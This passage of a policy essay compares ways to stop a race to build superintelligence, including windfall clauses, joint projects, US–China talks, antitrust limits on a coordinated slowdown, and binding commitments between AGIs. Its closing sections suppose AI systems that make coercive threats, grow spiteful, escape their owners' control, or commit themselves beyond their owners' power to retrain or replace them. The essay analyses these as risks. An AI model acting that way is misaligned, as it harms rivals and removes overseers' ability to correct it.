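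Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. An American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December. Back in Washington, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", a remark that Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes from CBS News.

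A limit on speed can work without sharing if everyone obeys it. In Gan's model, one common rule removes most of the danger without changing the winner's prize. But a limit is easier to enforce if the rivals also share the prize, because each then has less to gain by secretly exceeding it.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Narrows the winner-loser gap? | Applies before the effort? | Binds the eventual winner? | Can others verify it? | Includes every serious rival? |
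|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Slightly, since the public gets the money | Yes, if firms sign early | By contract, while courts can enforce it | Partly, through company accounts | Only firms that sign |
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | Only if OpenAI values a rival's success as its own | No, it starts near the end | No, it binds the developer that falls behind | Hardly, since OpenAI judges the trigger | One company |
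| Joint international project | Yes, among members | Yes, if rivals join early | Yes, while members share control | Inside the project, but not outside it | Only if the United States and China both join |
| Benefit sharing between states | Yes, if rivals get a large enough share | Yes, if states agree early | Only if others can punish a breach | Payments yes, secret research hardly | Depends on who signs |
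| Amodei's three steps | No | It limits the effort itself | It limits all developers, but does not divide the prize | Yes, through resident evaluators and inspections | Only at the third step |
| White House Accord and US–China talks | No | They set no limit on effort | No | Little | The accord covers companies, the talks two governments |

In theory, a joint project is the best option, but it would be the hardest to set up. The windfall clause is the easiest to adopt, since one firm can sign it alone, but it changes the race least. Neither the accord nor the talks address the reason for racing, although the talks may build contacts that a later bargain would need.

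### Would the winner pay?

The winner would have to keep a promise to share its gains when it is strongest. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could avoid the Windfall Clause through loopholes or creative accounting, and expect careful drafting to stop much of this. They concede that the clause probably cannot deal with a firm that openly defies its legal commitments. A firm with a decisive strategic advantage over governments could ignore their courts, and a state in that position could ignore a treaty.

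One reply is that such a winner would lose very little by sharing. If the value of wealth to its owner rises with the square root of the amount, a winner that gives away a tenth of its wealth loses about 5 percent of that value, and one that gives away half loses about 29 percent. Even a slight preference for keeping its word might then be enough to make it share. This is a reason for hope, but it would not reassure a rival who thinks the winner is spiteful or ruthless.

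Rivals can also put a promise to share into effect before anyone wins. For example, they might give one another seats on the bodies that control the AI systems, or jointly hold the necessary computing power, so that the winner would have to seize something to cheat. A lead might also never become decisive. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, and they cite others who think spies would soon erase any advantage.

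Promises to share are most reliable when the winner's lead is modest, because losers could still punish a winner who kept everything. In that case, though, the prize would also be smaller than racers imagine. A windfall clause suits a race for commercial profit much better than a race for world domination.

### When the prize is control

Sharing income narrows the gap between winning and losing only to the extent that the rivals want income. Suppose the prize of 100 consists of 20 in income and 80 in the power to shape what happens next. If the two sides agree to split the income evenly, the winner still ends up with 90 and the loser with 10, so each spends 20 on the contest instead of 25. If each side believes that the other's victory would be a disaster, control is worth even more to them and the income hardly matters.

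Bessent argued in November 2026 that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Altman's April principles present a choice between superintelligence controlled by a few companies and superintelligence spread widely among people. He wants wide access, and Desmarais quotes his view that the only solution is "for no one to have the ring". Wide access leaves losers better off, but it does not settle who decides what the next model will be allowed to do, and the company that builds it could withdraw access later.

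The rivals could bargain over control directly, by giving each side a veto over the uses it fears most. Two governments that disagree about almost everything may still both prefer that neither uses AI to disarm the other. A mutual ban on such uses removes part of the 80 from the contest without dividing it. Such a ban is again difficult to verify, because a side may break it with systems the other has never seen.

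### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, the test that American courts apply to payments for delaying generic drugs. A joint promise by several laboratories to slow development could look like a limit on output, but a promise to invest together in safety research, with each laboratory setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court. Existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

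Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or waivers. By October 2026, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a barrier to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns.

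Critics of an exemption include Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post before him and thinks companies do not need one for legitimate safety work. In 2014 the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and similar guidance might cover much safety work. It would probably not cover an agreement about when to release a model or how fast to train the next one.

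Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement between AI laboratories to slow down. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, quotes several of them. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have weakened their legal position by speaking of slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He suggests they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end.

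Clubic also cites the European Commission's case against carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. They paid about a billion dollars. An agreement to test models more thoroughly would raise quality rather than hold it down, so the case is more of a warning against agreements that cap safety.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. His suspicion is reasonable, because companies in the drug settlements gained mainly at their customers' expense, and AI laboratories that limited their releases might raise prices too. The agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only dangerous capabilities, left prices alone and let outsiders check both. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its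 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

The windfall clause raises fewer problems, because a firm that donates its own profits does not restrict anyone's output. Paying a competitor to stop developing AI would resemble the drug deals. OpenAI could also draw scrutiny from regulators if it kept its promise, since an agreement with a rival to stop competing would remove one of the leading developers from the market. A law or treaty that applied to every developer would make private agreements unnecessary.

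### Too much power in one project

A joint project ends the race by replacing several developers with one. Outsiders would lose the protection of competition, because no rival could expose the project's mistakes, offer an alternative or resist its demands. In its charter, OpenAI warns against unduly concentrating power, but keeping its promise to join forces with a rival might do that.

But a race can concentrate power too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself above all others, leaving them without a vote. A joint project at least starts with several owners. It could also cover only the most dangerous stage of research and leave applications to competing firms.

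Its members could require broad consent before using the most powerful systems. In a group of five, requiring unanimity would let any one member block a decision in an emergency, while requiring only a majority would let three members shut out the other two and use the systems against them. Neither rule would protect countries outside the group unless the members also promised them a share of the benefits.

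### Promises between AI systems

Many of these agreements fail because people and governments cannot bind themselves, but advanced AI systems might be able to. Clifton sets out this argument in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). His example is two countries that would like to draw lots for an indivisible holy site but, like the two patent firms, cannot bind the loser to accept the result.

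Two AGIs in that position could show each other copies of themselves, so that each could check what the other had committed to do. They could also build a new AI together whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a value handshake. They could still reach an agreement if their strength were hidden. An AGI could reveal its strength on condition that the other promised not to exploit the information, and the two could then hold a lottery in which each had the same chance of winning as in a fight. Clifton cites a mathematical result that players who can make conditional commitments and share a random draw can reach any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

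That result allows unfair bargains as well as fair ones. In the patent race, suppose firm 2's AI commits to spending 100 on the race unless firm 1 accepts 1 percent of the prize. Firm 1 cannot gain by racing against 100, so it does better to accept. If both AIs make this threat before learning of the other's, each demands 99 and both carry out their threats. They spend 200 on a prize of 100, and each loses 50 on average. Two humans who could not bind themselves would have spent 50 between them. Clifton warns that greater credibility does not remove the danger of incompatible commitments, and that partial improvements in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging threats. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect binding commitments to help both cooperation and coercion.

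Clifton suggests some safeguards. An AGI could attach a second rule to each commitment, so that incompatible demands would lead to another round of bargaining instead of a fight. Designers could also give it a harmless substitute goal, so that a rival would threaten that goal instead of something people care about. Both ideas require some common understanding between systems from different developers.

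He also thinks early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can make themselves transparent, and that a developer in a close race may not take the time to build a more transparent one. Very complex systems might be impossible to check. Training that rewards systems for beating one another could also teach an AI to be spiteful, since harming a rival would count as much as doing well.

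Human control over AI systems is another obstacle. An AI can commit itself only if its owner cannot retrain or replace it, and few governments would give up that control to reassure an enemy. If an AI escaped its owner's control, people would have to bargain with it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems are especially likely in that case, partly because the balance of power could shift, and that bargaining would be harder still because an AI's abilities are difficult to measure.

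Commitments between AGIs also come too late to prevent the race to build AGI. Developers who expected their future systems to divide the gains peacefully would have less reason to hurry now. But each would have to trust a bargain between systems that nobody has built yet, and would want its own system to be the stronger one when the bargaining began.
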